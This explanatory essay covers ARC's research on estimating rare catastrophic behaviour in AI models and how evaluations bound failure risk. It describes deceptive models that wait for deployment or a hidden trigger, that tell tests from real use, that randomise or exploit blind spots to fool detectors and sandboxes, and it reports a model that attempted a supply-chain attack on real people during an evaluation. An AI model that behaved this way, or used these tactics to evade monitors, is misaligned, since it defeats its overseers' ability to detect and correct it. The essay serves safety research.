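In a mild case, D resembles the inputs that real users send, and r is 10. If the model is used a billion times and p is 10⁻¹³, the bound is 10⁹ × 10 × 10⁻¹³, or one in a thousand. By the 3/N rule, naive sampling would take 30 trillion runs without a failure to show that p is this small.

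The bound is much harder to use if the model misbehaves only on one exact string of 20 tokens. An evaluator who doesn't know the string might take D to be uniform over all 20-token strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the trigger has a probability of 1/50,000²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴. If one deployment input in a billion is the trigger, r is about 10⁸⁵. To keep the bound below 1% over a billion uses, p must be below 10⁻⁹⁶. But every string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ under D, so the model can meet this requirement only if it has no catastrophic string.

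The estimate therefore has to distinguish 10⁻⁹⁴ from zero. The main obstacle is accuracy, since even on random networks, cumulant propagation was no longer clearly more accurate than an estimate of zero once probabilities fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers also can't represent anything between zero and about 10⁻⁴⁵, but a program can get around that by working with logarithms.

A better choice of D makes the task easier. If D is the output of a language model that gives each token of the trigger a probability of one in ten, the trigger's probability rises to 10⁻²⁰. The evaluator can also mix distributions, for example by drawing uniform text 1% of the time and using the language model otherwise. Every string then keeps at least 1% of its uniform probability, so covering the strange strings increases r by a factor of at most 100. Mixing doesn't help much if the trigger is a random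 password, which is improbable under both distributions.

The value of r is also a guess, because nobody knows the deployment distribution in advance. An attacker who finds a catastrophic input can send it every time, and the chance of a catastrophe is then 100%, however small p was.

### A model that waits for deployment

The main motivation for this research is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until it recognises that it is in deployment. Hilton's model that waits for the year 2032 is an example. To detect such a model, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe on an input distribution wide enough to include anything the model might see in deployment.

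Even if the model couldn't tell training from deployment, it could escape detection by acting at random. ARC points out that a model usually spends longer in deployment than in training, so an action too rare to show up in training could still occur in deployment.

A model that looks for clues about whether it is being tested will sometimes misread them. Suppose it mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in 10¹² inputs. A red team that tries ten million inputs has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing this happen. If it doesn't, the red team's results are the same as for a benign model. An estimator that doesn't need to find such an input might still detect the difference.

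ARC argues that this estimate could be quite inaccurate and still be useful. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model should almost never produce one by accident. If the probability were 10⁻⁴⁰ for a benign model and 10⁻¹² for a deceptive one, an estimate for the deceptive model that was a billion times too low would be 10⁻²¹, still far above the benign model's probability.

### Training on failures and training on an estimate

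The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training on inputs found by a red team. This can miss failures because users may try inputs the red team didn't consider, attackers may search with more resources than the red team, and a deceptive model may behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

Training a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe doesn't require an input that causes one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes adjusting the input distribution D to raise the estimate and adjusting the model to lower it. The red team therefore only has to supply a distribution on which a catastrophe might happen.

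Suppose that, as in Hilton's example, a model misbehaves only when three independent neurons all fire, and that each fires on one input in a thousand. The probability of misbehaviour is then 10⁻⁹, so a sample of 10,000 random inputs has only a one in 100,000 chance of containing a failure to train on. But each neuron fires on about ten of those inputs, which is enough to roughly estimate its firing rate and how that rate changes with the weights. Halving any one of the three rates halves the probability of misbehaviour, so the developer can train the model to reduce this risk using only inputs on which it behaved well.

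Only some estimation methods have this advantage, since importance sampling still has to find failures. Latent adversarial training also avoids searching for inputs. It looks for small changes to a model's activations that cause bad outputs, and trains the model to resist them. ARC compares this to sampling from the observed activations with Gaussian noise added.

Training a model to lower an estimated probability may lower the estimate while raising the true probability. In the example, suppose training reduces each neuron's rate to 10⁻⁵ but also makes the three fire together. If the estimator still assumes independence, its estimate would fall from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, while the true probability would rise to 10⁻⁵. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, lists this kind of failure among his main worries. He still considers the general idea promising and thinks researchers could usefully test it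 with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. The only experiment so far, mechanistic distillation, used tiny networks and no rare events.

### The choice of input distribution

Matolcsi distinguishes two uses of an estimate. A developer who wants a forecast needs the real deployment distribution, while one who only wants a number to reduce can choose any distribution that exposes the failure.

His example of a forecast concerns a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But if the same two prompts have all three, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. How often the properties occur together depends on what people write, so no analysis of the model's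 weights can fully determine it.

ARC's usual reply is that the estimate only has to reflect what the model knows. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the estimator should find this in the model's weights. Matolcsi accepts this as a reasonable standard for catching a scheming model, but he doubts that models know how often they will misbehave by accident, so he expects little help with ordinary failures. He also writes that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what "knows" means here. One clear meaning would be the probability a scheming model assigns to its chosen signal when it plans. But getting a model to reveal such a belief is an older problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, and carrying distributions through layers doesn't obviously help with it.

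The distribution used for training doesn't have to match deployment, but it has to include inputs that would convince the model. An audience member at Hilton's talk asked why a probability on ordinary inputs would be informative about adversarial ones. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, because someone still has to think of plausible situations. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs or having other AI systems modify them, but concedes that neither would expose every deceptive model.

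In the hardest example, from Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so fake ones don't trigger the bad behaviour. A random 1,024-bit string has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the two factors. The effect of training against a risk that small would be indistinguishable from noise.

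Hilton responds that an evaluator could define the distribution by a property, even if they can't sample from it. For example, the evaluator could specify "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048", and the estimator would reason about those inputs without knowing the factors. If that worked, r would no longer be astronomical. But Matolcsi knows of no proposed method for doing this, and the evaluator would still have to think of RSA-2048.

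### Accidental catastrophes on nonsense inputs

Almost all strings drawn from a uniform distribution are nonsense, and a harmless model might respond to some of them with an output that the detector labels catastrophic. If this happens with probability 10⁻³⁰, adding a trigger with probability 10⁻⁹⁴ changes the total only in about the 64th digit, so no realistic estimator could distinguish the model with the trigger from the harmless one.

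Wu and Hilton reply that the definition of a catastrophe must be so demanding that a model could never meet it by accident. This looks achievable if accidental outputs are random tokens, because one particular 100-token plan would then appear with probability 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Even if 10³⁰⁰ different plans were catastrophic, their total probability would be 10⁻¹⁷⁰, far below that of a 20-token trigger.

However, language models often respond to nonsense with fluent text, which makes a coherent but dangerous answer much more likely than if they produced random tokens. Matolcsi imagines prompting ChatGPT with ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many unlikely stories could lead to that ending.

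Those words alone would not count as a catastrophe under a demanding definition, so the example is a stronger objection to forecasting odd behaviour than to detecting deliberate harm. But the detector can also make mistakes. Small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and a detector may have similar weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center accepts that if benign models trigger such false alarms more often than deceptive models slip up, the estimate can't be used to tell the two apart. A demanding definition also leaves out some serious harms, and a developer would need other tests for those.

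### A detector that can be fooled

ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that the developer trusts as the catastrophe detector. This system would have more time than the stronger model, could question that model about its proposal, and could run its own experiments. It could also label anything it didn't understand as catastrophic.

The detector doesn't have to catch every catastrophe. If it catches each catastrophic output with probability at least s, the true rate is at most the labelled rate divided by s. With p as the labelled probability, the bound becomes

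T r p / s.

A detector that catches only one catastrophe in a million loosens the bound by a factor of a million, which is small compared with an r of 10⁸⁵.

The argument fails if the detector has no chance of catching some catastrophic outputs. A deceptive model that knew about these outputs could choose them, and even a perfect estimate of the labelled probability would be zero. Training could make this worse, because it would penalise only the catastrophes that the detector can detect.

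ARC hopes to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection. This method would explain why the detector normally labels the model's outputs as safe, then flag any output that gets the same label for an unusual reason. The developer would train the model to avoid both these flagged outputs and those the detector labels unsafe. This requires a detector that the model can fool only on purpose, and ARC describes the method only in outline.

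A more capable detector also makes the estimation harder, because the estimator has to analyse the model and the detector together. If the detector has 100 layers and reasons for 10,000 tokens, its calculation involves about a million layer steps, and cumulant propagation already works poorly with 32 layers.

Some researchers think a developer could instead monitor the model's outputs in deployment and block the dangerous ones, without having to guess the input distribution. ARC replies that running the detector on every output may cost too much, and that blocking an action can itself be catastrophic when there is no safe alternative.

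### Agents that act over many steps

Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of a single output token, but the failures they worry about involve long plans and actions in the outside world. When an audience member raised this, Hilton agreed that a useful method would have to cover repeated sampling and the results of any programs the model runs. He admitted this was a very ambitious goal.

The problem definition can cover an agent if x includes every random choice and every rule that determines how the outside world responds. But the evaluator must then specify those responses in advance, and small errors in their probabilities multiply. Suppose each response in deployment is at most 1.1 times as likely as in the simulated world. After 200 responses, r can be as high as 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. After 1,000 responses, it can reach about 2.5 × 10⁴¹.

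If an agent searches the web before it acts, the probability of a catastrophe depends on what it finds there as well as on the model. ARC again replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own predictions about what it will find. This may be enough to detect an agent with a harmful plan, but not to forecast how often an agent without one will find a page that leads it to do harm.

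### How accurate the estimate has to be

No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network, since the general problem is at least as hard as finding values that make a logical formula true. ARC claims that an estimator can still detect that a model sometimes chooses to cause harm.

An example from the Alignment Research Center shows why this is difficult. Suppose a detector labels an action catastrophic only when it scores too high in 20 directions, and a separate feature of the model produces each high score. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. That is a reasonable estimate of how often a benign model would trigger the detector by accident. But a deceptive model would activate all 20 features together whenever it decided to act, and an estimator that assumed independence would give 10⁻⁴⁰ for that model too. To avoid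 this error, the estimator has to detect that the features share a cause, which is the model's decision to act.

Methods that summarise one layer at a time can lose this kind of connection. ARC describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and whose second layer computes it again and checks that the two answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that can't follow the function treats them as independent coin flips and gives a match a probability of 50%. If a trigger required 40 separate such checks, the estimate would be about a trillion times too low.

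One possible fix is to allow only combinations of activations that some real input could produce. But then the estimate can be positive only if a catastrophic input exists, and finding out whether one does may be infeasible. ARC therefore expects to need estimates based on summary properties of the activations across the whole network, without defining a full probability distribution.

### What current evaluations can show

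Current evaluations mostly run a model in test scenarios and look for bad behaviour. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models to act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage.

The 3/N rule determines how much a clean result can prove. The table uses round numbers of independent trials for illustration.

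| Trials with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit | Upper limit if reviewers catch only half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | 0.0006% |

One failure in N trials raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 3/N to about 4.7/N. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 Llama-3.1-8B responses to each of a set of harmful requests, and 26% of the requests produced no harmful responses. The upper limit for each of these requests is 0.03%, so a million responses to one of them could still include 300 harmful ones.

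Combining the 3/N limit with the T r p bound gives an upper limit of 3Tr/N on the chance of any failure in T uses. To bring this limit below 1%, the developer needs more than 300Tr clean trials. Even if deployment inputs follow the test distribution exactly, that is more than 300 trials for every use of the model.

Repeated runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than this suggests. Suppose 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the model misbehaves. The evaluator then has only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit for a new scenario is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The estimate also depends on the quality of the labels. The institute's researchers had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune an automatic grader on, so they relied on people reading the transcripts.

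If a model misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in deployment, it will behave well in every trial it recognises as a test, so running more of these trials won't reveal the misbehaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it doesn't say so.

Published judgements about the overall risk use words instead of probabilities, so nobody can check them against a count of trials or put them into the T r p bound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was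 "very low but not negligible", but warned that some concerning behaviours might remain undetected. It also recommended investigating further whether the model recognises tests.

Some serious failures happen often enough that evaluators can find them without a special estimator. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during deployment. An evaluator who excluded those trials could badly underestimate the failure rate.

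UK AISI also stresses that alignment is only one protection against this behaviour, and it has been improving its sandboxing (isolating the model from outside systems) and monitoring. If a sandbox stops 99% of catastrophic actions, the bound on the risk is 100 times lower. But the 99% figure has to hold for the actions the model would actually take, and a deceptive model might wait until the sandbox was weak.
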